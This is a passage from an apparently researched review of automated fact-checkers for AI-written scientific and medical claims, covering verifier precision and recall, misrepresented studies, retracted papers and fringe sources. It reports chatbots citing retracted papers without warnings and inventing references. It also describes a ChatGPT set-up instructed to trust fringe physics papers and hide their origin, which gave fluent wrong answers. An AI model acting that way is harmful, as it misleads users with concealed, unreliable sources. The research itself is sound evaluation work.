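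Two checkers scored the paragraphs. OpenFActScore, a free version of FActScore, compared each claim with the five closest paragraphs of the survey or encyclopaedia article. VeriScore compared each claim with Google results, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues restricted to documents from the past year to avoid outdated evidence. Under this rule, a search in 2026 would exclude the 2024 cardiology guideline itself and leave only later texts that quote it, accurately or not.

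Across 15,000 paragraphs by six models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.22, so one score accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other (0.22²). Both checkers split the paragraphs in the same way, so splitting cannot explain the low correlation. Their different sources are the most likely reason, but the checkers also used different verifiers and score formulas, and the experiment did not separate these effects.

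Results for individual topics suggest that the better source depends on the topic. On polypropylene, a common plastic, the average score was 0.24 with the survey article and 0.67 with the web. On a specialised solid electrolyte for batteries, it was 0.72 with the survey and 0.19 with the web. The survey probably omits many everyday facts about the plastic, while recent web pages probably contain little about the electrolyte.

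The choice of checker can change which model scores higher. OpenScholar, a model with extra training on scientific papers, scored lower than the general model it was built on when the checker used the survey as its source (0.628 versus 0.650), but higher when the checker used the web (0.629 versus 0.604).

VeriScore found most of its evidence on scientific sites such as ScienceDirect and Nature, but it also used social media, and its most frequent source in arts and humanities was Facebook. A Facebook post may be correct, but it can be published without anyone checking it, and the verifier has no rule for giving it less weight than a journal article.

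Scores also varied by field. VeriScore scores were highest in life sciences and lowest in arts and humanities, and OpenFActScore scores were lower in the social sciences and humanities than in other fields. Abu Ahmad and colleagues warn against reading these figures as differences in accuracy, because fields differ in the quality of the available sources and in what counts as a fact.

SciFactCheck also tested whether confident wording indicates accuracy. A program rated the certainty of each sentence from 1 to 6, and the average rating was unrelated to either checker's score. Models with extra scientific training sounded slightly more certain than general models (a median of 4.87 against 4.84), but assigned lower probabilities to their own words and had lower scores from both checkers. These results only weakly support the claim that tone does not reveal errors, because nearly all the paragraphs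 sounded about equally certain and unreliable accuracy scores would hide a modest link.

### Poor checkers or disputed labels?

To test the checkers, Abu Ahmad and colleagues recruited two annotators in each field, all with at least a bachelor's degree in it. The annotators read 958 claims by two models on 50 concepts, half with especially high scores and half with especially low ones. For each claim, they decided whether it was scientific enough to check and, if so, whether the evidence supported it. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the second question.

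| Field | Between annotators | VeriScore and annotators | OpenFActScore and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 0.39 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Life sciences | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Arts and humanities | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| All fields | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

VeriScore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. But the comparison was biased in VeriScore's favor, because the annotators worked from the survey article and the web snippets VeriScore had found. OpenFActScore's agreement with the annotators was 0.05, barely better than chance.

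Disputed labels account for part of this. Suppose the two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, and each marks the right share of claims as supported. The kappa between them is then the square of the kappa between either one and the truth. With a value of 0.30 between annotators, even a perfect checker would have a kappa of only

√0.30 ≈ 0.55

with one of them. VeriScore reached about half of that and OpenFActScore about a tenth. In life sciences, where the annotators agreed best, the limit would be about 0.75, and VeriScore reached 0.32. In arts and humanities it would be about 0.24, so the labels there can hardly distinguish a good checker from a bad one. If the comparison used only labels on which both annotators agreed, the limits would be higher and the checkers would look worse.

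Disputed labels and weak checkers therefore both seem to lower the figures. The life sciences results are the best evidence that VeriScore itself falls short. But they cover only medical topics, and the other fields except arts and humanities were similarly narrow. For example, all the engineering concepts came from materials science.

Kappa can also be low because nearly all the labels are the same. The annotators agreed on 89 per cent of the claims about ultra-processed foods, but kappa was 0. In other cases the annotators seem to have really disagreed. For example, they agreed on only 3 of 20 claims about models that generate video. Random guessing would rarely produce so little agreement, so they were probably applying different standards. If so, there is no single set of correct labels, and the estimate of 0.55 does not apply.

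Many disputes were about vague claims. The annotators disagreed on whether they could check the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" coatings for medical implants, because it doesn't specify what they are superior to. Both thought they could check the claim that micropores are less than 2 nanometres in size. A wrong threshold is more like the claim about micropores. The low overall agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well people or programs would judge thresholds, provided the claim specifies the guideline and its year.

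Annotators also seem to agree more often when the question is narrower. Those for HalluHard, who decided whether one named source supported a claim, agreed 92.5 per cent of the time. Annotators who judged claims against a survey article and assorted web snippets agreed 72 per cent of the time.

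## Comparing a claim with the right passage

Even if the search retrieves the footnote that gives 170, the verifier must still detect that 175 contradicts it. This takes more than comparing two numbers, and verifiers sometimes accept false claims and reject true ones.

### What the verifier has to decide

The footnote in the 2024 guideline gives a minimum rate of 170 and a duration, "generally lasting more than 5 min". The table covers the questions the verifier must answer when comparing the footnote with the claim.

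| Question | Running example | What could mislead the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Do both texts cover the same condition and patients? | Yes, both are about episodes that an implanted device detects | A passage about smartwatches, which the definition does not cover |
| Do they use the same quantity and unit? | Yes, both give the atrial rate in beats per minute | A text that gives the time between beats: 170 per minute is one beat every 353 milliseconds |
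| Are they equally firm? | Yes, both state a fixed minimum rate | The word "generally", which applies only to the duration |
| Do they really contradict each other? | Yes, because they disagree about an episode at 172 | A claim worded so that both numbers can be right |

A claim can give a different number from the passage without contradicting it. The claim "episodes of at least 175 beats per minute count as atrial high-rate episodes" is true, because every such episode also meets the threshold of 170. It is false only as a complete definition, which would exclude an episode at 172. If a splitter rewords the definition this way, the verifier receives a true claim and can reasonably accept it.

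The verifier also has to notice which document the claim is about. *Role of atrial high-rate episodes in stratifying thromboembolic risk* (Saglietto, Ballatore and colleagues, 2023) lists a threshold of more than 180 for the 2016 European guideline and more than 190 for a 2017 international consensus statement. A correct claim about either document only appears to contradict the footnote.

How firmly a claim is worded matters most for treatment recommendations. According to ESC, each recommendation in the 2024 guideline names the treatment, the patients, the expected benefit and any exceptions, in that order. Under one recommendation, anticoagulants "may be considered" (Class IIb) for patients whose atrial fibrillation causes no symptoms and shows up only on a device, if their risk of blood clots is raised and their risk of bleeding is not high. A claim could name the right drug and disease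 and still be wrong because it uses "should be considered" or leaves out either the clot risk or the bleeding exception.

### A test with verdicts checked by hand

Masimov and colleagues tested how well a verifier makes these judgements. Their test has 160 questions, all of which Baghirli reviewed. Of these, 100 describe a patient from a published case report and 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. Half are about the 2025 guideline on heart valve disease, and the rest are about guidelines on atrial fibrillation (2024), heart muscle disease (2023) and prevention (2021).

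GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into claims and verified them. It had to rely only on the five retrieved passages and return "refuted" only if one clearly contradicted the claim. The passages came from 627 records of text, tables and figures, which the researchers had compared with the guidelines by hand. The collection held only one edition of each guideline, so the verifier could not be misled by older editions (see "When published text appears to support the error").

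The researchers ran the procedure three times with each of four search set-ups, which gave 1,920 final answers (160 × 4 × 3). Within each run, all four set-ups checked the same claims. On its first pass, the verifier flagged 606 claims, counting repeats. The researchers compared every flagged claim with the guidelines, and Baghirli then reviewed the claims they considered wrong.

| Result of the manual check | Flagged claims | Share |
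|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline does not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Precision was therefore between 45 and 51 per cent, depending on the search set-up. Anyone relying on the verifier would have counted about twice as many errors as there were.

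Some of these labels are debatable. The 37 claims from other editions count as false alarms, but a doctor who needs the current rule would want to know about them. Counting them as errors would raise the overall precision from 47 to 53 per cent. Baghirli also seems to have reviewed only the claims that the researchers labelled as errors, so no clinician checked the 235 that they attributed to verifier mistakes.

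The 284 real errors were repeats of the 59 distinct ones mentioned under "Kinds of subtle error". Most were wrong numbers (42 per cent) or misstated recommendations (37 per cent). The others were rules applied to the wrong patients (10 per cent) and citations to parts of a guideline that do not contain what was attributed to them (10 per cent). Most of the errors were therefore small changes to real guideline content.

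Precision can be much higher on other tasks. *One note in three* (2026) audited medical notes written by AI systems, and in a blind review a physician upheld 20 of 21 errors that the audit had confirmed (95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 77 to 99). A panel had already screened these errors, while the 606 flags in the cardiology test came straight from a single model. A note can also be compared with a transcript of the same patient's appointment, whereas a guideline gives general rules and the verifier has to work out whether they apply.

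### Smaller passages and narrower searches

The table gives the results for the four search set-ups, which differed in passage size and in how much of the collection they searched. Recall is the share of the 59 distinct errors that the verifier flagged, and the single-run figure is averaged over the three runs.

| Search set-up | Flagged | Real errors | Precision | Recall, one run | Recall, three runs combined |
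|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 45% | 36% | 71% |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 47% | 38% | 71% |
| Small passages, right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45% | 38% | 73% |
| Small passages, right section only | 154 | 78 | 51% | 41% | 80% |

Large passages kept a whole table of recommendations together, while small ones held a single recommendation with its class. With small passages, the verifier flagged nine more real errors but also four more correct claims. Limiting the search to the right guideline made little difference, but limiting it to the right section as well gave the best results on every measure. The section filter probably removed passages that looked relevant but were about a different condition.

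These gains are uncertain. With about 150 flagged claims per set-up, a difference of six percentage points in precision could easily be due to chance. The filters also relied on knowing which section each question came from. A doctor looking something up may know the right guideline, but a chatbot user often will not.

Small passages can also make a true claim look unsupported if the claim combines facts from distant parts of a document. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested this by giving Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to check claims, whole documents and then the same documents in pieces of about 500 tokens. When no single piece shared as much wording with the claim as the whole document did, the model's verdict changed from supported to unsupported in more than 10 per cent of cases on 8 of 11 collections. It changed the other way in less than 5 per cent of cases.

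### Why recall is hard to pin down

A single run missed most of the known errors, with a recall of 36 to 41 per cent. Combining three runs raised recall to between 71 and 80 per cent. Both ranges are based on the 59 errors that the verifier flagged at least once, in some run and with some search set-up. Errors it missed every time are not counted, so the true recall could be lower.

The single-run figures may also understate how often the verifier catches mistakes, because each run apparently started with a new answer from GPT-5.4. If only one of the model's three answers contained a mistake, the verifier had nothing to catch in the other two runs, but they still count as misses. For the same reason, repeated runs may help less with checking one particular answer than the rise to 71–80 per cent suggests.

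Comparing the search set-ups avoids this problem because the verifier checked the same claims with each one. Over the three runs, it flagged 31 of the 59 errors with every set-up and 13 with only one. Some of its misses must therefore come from the choice of passages or from inconsistent verdicts. A flag is also more likely to be right when the set-ups agree. Of the distinct claims flagged with all four set-ups, 56 per cent were wrong, compared with 26 per cent of those flagged with only one.

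### How accepted claims can be mostly right when recall is low

To find errors the verifier had missed, Baghirli read 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. Five were wrong: the two with the threshold of 175, the overly broad exercise advice, the Class IIa recommendation raised to Class I, and a claim that excluded a blood pressure of 130 from a target range that includes it. None contained invented clinical content.

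The sample deliberately included every claim that a second model had disputed, so 5 per cent overestimates the error rate for all accepted claims. After correcting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2 per cent were wrong, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.7 per cent. That is 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims, with an interval of 95 to 963.

These numbers allow a second estimate of recall, provided they cover the same claims as the flagged errors. The estimate should use the 284 flagged errors rather than the 59 distinct ones, because the 284, like the 14,274 accepted claims, include repeats across all runs and search set-ups. However, the 284 come from the first pass, and the paper does not say whether all the accepted claims do. There are about seven accepted claims per answer, which would fit a single pass. If some come from later rewrites, the calculation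 overstates the number of missed errors and understates recall.

With the best estimate of missed errors,

recall = 284 / (284 + 452) ≈ 0.39

The table shows the same calculation at both ends of the confidence interval.

| | Few missed errors | Best estimate | Many missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 284 | 284 | 284 |
| Wrong claims accepted | 95 | 452 | 963 |
| Recall | 75% | 39% | 23% |
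| Share of all claims that are wrong | 2.5% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Share of accepted claims that are wrong | 0.7% | 3.2% | 6.7% |

About 4.9 per cent of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong before any checking, and the verifier reduced this only to 3.2 per cent among the claims it accepted. The 3.2 per cent miss rate is low because GPT-5.4 made few errors to begin with, so the verifier could still have missed most of them.

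The recall of 39 per cent is close to the 36 to 41 per cent for a single run, but this is partly a coincidence because the two measures count different things. The range from 23 to 75 per cent is very wide, and it accounts only for the small sample size, not for any mistakes by Baghirli, the study's only clinician.

### When the program rewrites what it flags

When the verifier flagged a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix it and the verifier checked the new version, for up to three rounds. This corrected 38 of the 59 distinct errors and reduced 8 more to a weaker, more defensible form. Of the 1,920 final answers, 32 (1.7 per cent) had a real error among the claims still flagged. Each run cost less than two cents per question and search set-up.

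The 1.7 per cent leaves out errors that the verifier accepted. If there were 452 such errors, they would average about one for every four answers, with a range from one in 20 to one in two. Rewriting may have removed some by chance, but the 1.7 per cent is still much lower than the share of final answers that contained any error.

Masimov and colleagues describe the reduction in errors as roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 wrong claims with 32 wrong answers. Those answers contained 49 wrong claims, so flagged errors fell about sixfold.

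Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 errors that remained, mostly because the verifier had marked correct claims as refuted. It did this to 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline. GPT-5.4, which had instructions to fix them, made 15 false and 17 weaker.

False alarms are therefore more harmful when a program acts on them automatically than when an editor reviews them. An editor who looks up the guideline loses some time but can leave the claim as it is.

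### What a stronger second judge changed

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims and 300 accepted ones, using the same instructions and passages as the verifier. The two models agreed on 74 per cent of the claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, which counts as moderate agreement.

The second judge confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, but it also upheld 113 of the 235 objections that the researchers had classed as verifier mistakes. Keeping only the flags on which both models agreed would have raised precision from 47 to 61 per cent but discarded 50 real errors. In some of the 113 cases, both models may have been right and the manual label wrong. Even if the label was wrong in all 113, the verifier's precision would be only 66 per cent.

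The second judge refuted 11 of the 300 accepted claims, and Baghirli found that 3 of those 11 were wrong. Only 2 of the 89 other claims she read were wrong. Different verdicts from the models are therefore a good reason to ask an expert.

A second judge, GPT-5.4, refuted about a third of the missed errors, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on only five errors. The judge refuted three of those five and marked a fourth as unverifiable, but Baghirli, who found them, had read all the disputed claims and fewer than a third of the others. Errors that the judge refuted were therefore more likely to be found, and the estimate corrects for this. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have missed some errors for the same reasons it made them.

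The three errors that the larger model refuted show that search was not the only obstacle. Both models had the same passages, so the evidence against these claims was probably in them, and the smaller model failed to use it.

Adding worked examples to the verifier's instructions, which had none, might also help. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), adding examples improved 11 of the 12 general models tested, and OpenAI's o1 with examples did best. A small model trained specifically to check claims did much worse than the larger ones on claims that required several steps of reasoning.

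Models with similar overall accuracy can disagree about which claims are wrong. Godbole and Jia tested five verifiers on claims paired with source documents. The two best, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo, had average balanced accuracies of 77 and 76 per cent. But on 5 of 14 collections, fewer than half of the claims that either model flagged were flagged by both. On a collection of expert questions, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68 per cent of the supported claims and caught 53 per cent of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B did nearly the reverse.

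Such differences make automatic error rates unreliable. On one set of interview summaries, all five verifiers had balanced accuracies of 68 to 72 per cent, but three underestimated the share of unsupported claims and two overestimated it. GPT-4-turbo's estimate was up to 13 percentage points too low for single claims and up to 30 points too low for whole summaries. Adjusting a verifier's cut-off using claims that people had labelled reduced this kind of error, from an average of 14.4 points to 3.4 in one group of answers. These verifiers date from 2024 and earlier, so newer ones may be more accurate, but a developer would still need some labelled claims to find out.

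### One wrong detail in text that otherwise matches

A subtle error leaves most of the wording intact, so the claim still looks faithful to the source. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the source. In summaries and long answers to questions, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most wording with the source. They were also more likely to reject true claims that expressed the source in different words. A verifier that is supposed to judge meaning can therefore make the same mistakes as a word-overlap score.

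Sometimes the source does not contain the detail. Plain-language summaries of medical research, for example, often add definitions and background for lay readers. For *PlainQAFact*, You and Guo (2025) had annotators compare 200 such summaries with the original abstracts. Added explanations made up 44 per cent of the sentences, and about two-thirds of these had no matching text in the abstract.

You and Guo's checker turns each sentence into questions, answers them from the evidence, and compares the answers with the original sentence. For added explanations, it searches medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, as well as the abstract, which raised the AUROC for these explanations from 0.73 to 0.81. For sentences that only simplified the abstract, the checker reached an AUROC of 0.95 using the abstract alone.

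These scores probably overstate how well the checker would detect a subtle error. GPT-4o created the false summaries by altering every sentence, so each contained many errors. On texts from another collection, where language models had made the errors on their own, the AUROC for whole summaries was only 0.66. That figure is uncertain (99% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.82) because there were only 33 false texts and the labels were imperfect. The checker also compares answers with BERTScore, which is poor at distinguishing 175 from 170.

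Tests on peer reviews of scientific papers show how much harder it is to find one wrong detail in a long text. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model planted errors such as a wrong number or an invented comparison in reviews of machine-learning papers. Checkers judged whole reviews or single sentences against the paper under review. The table shows their accuracy.

| Checker | Whole review | Single sentence |
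|---|---|---|
| Four specialised verifiers | 0.51–0.52 | 0.49–0.64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-32B with training on planted errors | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Half of the reviews contained an error, so guessing would score 0.50. Judging from the published scores, about a third of the sentences contained one, so a checker that never flagged a sentence would score about 0.67. The specialised verifiers were therefore close to useless here. GPT-5.2 did much better on sentences, but when checking whole reviews it flagged 89 per cent of the altered ones and about 73 per cent of the originals.

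Training made the biggest difference. However, people wrote the original reviews and a model planted the errors, so the trained checker may have learned to spot machine-written sentences instead of errors. Its scores barely changed when other models planted the errors, but those sentences were also machine-written, so this result doesn't rule out that possibility.

Mistakes made by human reviewers are a better test. Lin and colleagues identified 20 such errors in 1,161 real reviews, and the trained checker caught all of them. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1 per cent. If this is the share of error-free reviews that it flagged, it raised about 250 false alarms, and only about one flag in fourteen was right. In another set of real reviews, some false alarms came from reviewers who had quoted exaggerated claims from the paper they were reviewing.

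## When published text appears to support the error

A checker can correctly split an answer into claims, find a relevant passage and read it accurately, and still accept a false claim because a published text supports it or appears to. This can happen in four ways.

| What the search finds | Example | Why a verifier might accept the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A sound study that shows less than the claim | An experiment on infected cells, for the claim that a drug cures patients | The result points the same way |
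| An outdated source | The 2020 guideline, for the threshold of 175 | The numbers match |
| A wrong or retracted publication | The 2025 article that attributes 175 to the 2024 guideline | The article contains the same mistake |
| A fringe source | A paper that derives a constant of nature from the packing of spheres | The paper argues for this very claim |

If a claim goes beyond what a sound study found, the study itself often contains the evidence against the claim, and a good enough verifier could find it. But an outdated, wrong or fringe source does support the false claim, so the verifier needs information from other sources.

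### Real studies stretched too far

The main tests of this problem use false health claims that cited real research. For *MISSCI*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) started from 527 articles on HealthFeedback, a website where scientists review health claims. Their annotators went through 8,695 links in these articles and found 208 that led to a study a reviewed claim had misrepresented. They then reconstructed the faulty argument behind 184 claims, most of them about COVID-19.

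Each reconstruction starts with a real finding from the study, then lists the gaps between that finding and the claim, an average of 2.4 per claim. For each gap, the annotators wrote the false assumption needed to bridge it and labelled that assumption with one of nine fallacies.

| Fallacy | Faulty step |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | Ignoring evidence against the claim |
| False equivalence | Treating two similar things as the same |
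| Causal oversimplification | Mistaking a link for a cause, or one cause for the only one |
| Hasty generalisation | Relying on too small a sample |
| Biased sample | Relying on an unrepresentative sample |
| Composition | Assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse |
| Ambiguity | Using an unclear term in two senses |
| False dilemma | Allowing only two options when there are more |
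| Impossible expectations | Rejecting something useful because it is imperfect |

Exclusion and false equivalence account for 45 per cent of the labels. The categories overlap, and annotators who found the same gap often labelled it differently. Their agreement was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha. A single trained annotator found only about 73 per cent of the gaps in the final version.

Missci took its descriptions of studies from HealthFeedback articles, which explain the problem in plain language, but a real checker has to work from the study itself. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (Glockner, Hou and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces MissciPlus, which links these descriptions to passages in the original papers. A program preselected likely passages, and two biology students judged whether each one contained the information described. MissciPlus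 covers 114 claims, 84 of them for testing.

The students found no matching passage for 23 per cent of the descriptions. The most common reason was that the description concerned something the study had not done, such as including a control group of people who wore no masks, so there was no passage to retrieve.

### One claim, step by step

One of the false claims is that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. Its cited source is a 2005 study of a related drug, chloroquine. In the study, researchers infected Vero E6 cells, a laboratory line from monkey kidneys, with a coronavirus and then added chloroquine. Low doses cut infection by half, and high doses by 90 to 94 per cent.

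The claim is already a single short statement, so a splitter would leave it unchanged. A search would probably find the passage, because it is about a very similar drug and a coronavirus. A verifier that checked only the overall result, that a drug works against a coronavirus, would then accept the claim. To reject it, the verifier would have to identify what else must be true for the claim to follow.

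| In the study | In the claim | Assumption needed | Fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in a laboratory | Patients | What works in cells works in people | Composition |
| Chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine | The two drugs have the same effect | False equivalence |
| The virus that causes SARS | The virus that causes COVID-19 | The two viruses respond alike | False equivalence |

The passage contains all three facts in the left-hand column but presents none of them as a limitation. Only technical details, such as the name of the cells, indicate that no patients took part.

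### How often the studies misled the checkers

Search was not the main obstacle. When Glockner and colleagues gave an embedding model the claim and the passage it was based on, the model's top result revealed a gap 65 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for a random order. Its first ten results covered 61 per cent of the gaps. But much of this success came from passages like the one on chloroquine, which undermined the claim even though the claim was based on them.

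The verdicts were much worse. The researchers trained small fact-checking models on three collections of scientific claims, where the models were right 82 to 91 per cent of the time. All 84 test claims were false, but the models judged 37 to 56 per cent of them supported and no more than 20 per cent refuted, with the rest mixed or undecided. When a passage supplied the basis for a claim, the verdicts were much the same whether or not it also revealed a gap.

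General language models often rejected false claims when they saw no evidence but accepted them after reading it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) repeated the test on the same 84 claims with newer models in August 2026. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model accepted as true. For the four newer models, the figures with evidence come from a detailed prompt.

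| Model | No evidence | Passages from the study | Full study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 39 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 27 | not tested |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 44 | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 20 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 19 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13 | 27 | 39 |

Every model accepted more false claims with the study than without it. The increase was smaller for the newer models than for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, but the share of false claims they accepted still rose by a factor of about two to five.

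The figures without evidence may be low partly because HealthFeedback's articles are on the public web, and the models learned from them that these claims are false. The models would have less information about a claim that nobody had reviewed. Ghafoor and colleagues tested three models on ten false claims from 2025 and 2026. The models still rejected most of them, but ten claims are too few to be conclusive.

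Evidence also made the older models more likely to accept true claims, which came from two other collections. GPT-3.5 accepted 78 per cent of them with evidence and 47 per cent without it. With evidence, GPT-4 accepted only 5 percentage points more of the true claims, but 24 points more of the false ones. Supplying a relevant text therefore seems to make a model more likely to answer "true", partly regardless of what the text shows.

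More detailed instructions help somewhat. When GPT-5 had the full study and a short prompt, it called 33 per cent of the false claims incorrect. With detailed fact-checking instructions, it called 75 per cent incorrect. Most of this increase came from claims it had previously left undecided, and the share it accepted fell only from 21 to 16 per cent. The 2026 test had no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

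When the newer models did reject a claim, their reasons were usually sound. Ghafoor and colleagues divided the explanations into separate lines of reasoning and accepted 80 to 87 per cent of them, although few matched the human expert's reasoning. These figures may be too high, because the three tested models also served as judges and one of the researchers checked the reasoning against the studies. They still suggest that current models can identify such gaps, but not consistently.

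The claims in MissciPlus are cruder than most subtle errors. A chatbot that reports a trial's result but omits that all the participants were men makes a smaller mistake of the same kind. These experiments do not show how often a checker would accept such an answer.

### Outdated sources

The 2020 guideline cannot contain a warning that its threshold of 175 is out of date, because it was written before the 2024 edition. The cardiology test kept only one edition of each guideline, but a web search could find both.

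There seem to be no measurements of how often checkers accept technical claims because of superseded sources. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite mistake in an example from politics, which is useful only as a comparison. The system rejected a true claim about job growth in the 2000s because it retrieved accurate but lower figures from 2024.

A technical claim often omits its date because people state thresholds and recommended doses in the present tense. The verifier then has to determine whether the claim is about current practice and which document is current.

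### Wrong and retracted publications

A journal would probably not retract the 2025 article over one wrong threshold, so no database is likely to warn a checker about it.

Retracted papers are easier to study because there are lists of them. Readers should not rely on a retracted paper without other evidence, though some of its statements may still be true. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers. None of the reports mentioned the retractions or doubts. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, the researchers also asked ChatGPT whether specific claims from retracted papers were true. It rated almost two-thirds as true, partly true or consistent with research, and 1 per cent as false.

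Models that cannot search the web seldom recognise retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models identified between 12 and 18 per cent as retracted, but often gave the wrong reasons for the retraction.

Chatbots with web access did better, but still performed poorly. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether the journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS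 and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any paper.

The overviews are closest to retrieval-based checking because they were produced before anyone asked about retractions. Microsoft Copilot included a retracted paper without a warning in 2 of 15 cases, and SciSpace did so in 8. The researchers suggest that some research tools rely on databases that are slow to register retractions.

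In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took conclusions from 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each one. ChatGPT-4o relied on a retracted paper in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than two-thirds of these. Grok 3 relied on one in 69 answers and mentioned the retraction in fewer than half. DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, mainly because it invented references in 82 answers.

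All these tests deliberately led the models to retracted papers, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. *Dead Science Walking* proposes a score for how well a system avoids them:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

A system that cites 500 papers, including one retracted paper without a warning, scores 0.998. *Dead Science Walking* gives about this value as a likely baseline because retractions are rare. As with FActScore, a high average can hide a serious error. If a false claim comes from a retracted paper, that paper may be the search's closest match, even though retractions are rare overall.

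### Fringe sources

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, tested what happens when a model relies on papers that most physicists reject. The papers came from viXra, an online archive for alternative views, where many papers have the style and format of ordinary science. Two physicists chose ten on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant, which is about 1/137 and determines the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this constant but have no accepted theory that explains its value.

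The team then set up two versions of ChatGPT using GPT-5.1, one for each topic, and uploaded the papers without retraining the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and writing the instructions took a few hours more.

The physicists marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. The fringe version answered that the LIGO observatory had detected real waves, but that they were not ripples in spacetime. When asked whether the fine structure constant follows from the most efficient way to pack objects together, the fringe version answered yes and got 0 from both physicists. Ordinary ChatGPT answered that this had no theoretical basis and got 7 and 8.

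The answers were fluent and detailed, and the team's non-physicists write that they could not have told the two versions apart without help. This is the only direct evidence that the answers were convincing, because the team did not test them on outside readers.

The instructions made the result much more likely by telling the model to treat the ten papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. The experiment therefore shows what a model does when it is given a bad collection and told to trust it, not how often an ordinary search would pick up fringe papers. Collins and colleagues expect ordinary models to reflect mainstream science most of the time, because it dominates technical writing on the internet.

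The risk is probably greatest for narrow claims. Few mainstream physicists would write a paper denying a link between the fine structure constant and the packing of spheres, so a search for that exact claim may return mostly papers that argue for it.

### Weighing sources, dates and quality

A checker can gather many sources instead of trusting a single text, prefer recent ones, and give more weight to good studies. Each of these helps in some cases.

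Retractions are the easiest to deal with. A checker could look up every paper in the Retraction Watch database before using it, without needing a model's judgement. Models also tend to notice a retraction if the text mentions it. Thelwall's larger set of ordinary articles accidentally included three with "RETRACTED" at the start of the title, and the models recognised them in eight of nine attempts. The failures in the 2025 tests therefore came mostly from not looking up whether a paper had been retracted, which developers could fix.

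Comparing several sources works if the sources are independent. Ten articles that copied 175 from the 2020 guideline provide no evidence beyond the guideline itself. The political test by Zeng and colleagues shows another difficulty, though again only as a comparison. They checked statements by US presidential candidates against Reddit posts, which are much less reliable than journals. All five models were less accurate with retrieved posts than without them. Retrieving five posts instead of one improved accuracy for three models and reduced it for two. It also raised the share of claims with at least one misleading post from 21 to 45 per cent.

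When the models saw only misleading posts, their accuracy was between 28 and 46 per cent, compared with 61 to 75 per cent without posts. This drop is partly built into the test, because a post counted as misleading if it had led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict.

Preferring recent sources would rank the 2024 guideline above the 2020 one, which is right for a question about current practice, but it would also rank the 2025 article, which has the wrong number, above both. It is safer to check the document that the claim is about. This works for guidelines, standards and laws, where one text settles the question, but most scientific claims have no such text.

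Judging the quality of studies is the weakest part of the reply, at least with the models tested so far. Thelwall asked three open models whether ordinary published articles contained "clear errors" in their methods. Depending on the journal, Gemma 3 reported them in 97 to 100 per cent of articles, GPT-OSS in 58 to 95 per cent and DeepSeek R1 in 58 to 86 per cent. If a model objects to nearly every study, its objections cannot help a checker decide which ones to trust. Thelwall also checked 30 articles manually and found only two in which the alleged error was plausible and potentially serious.

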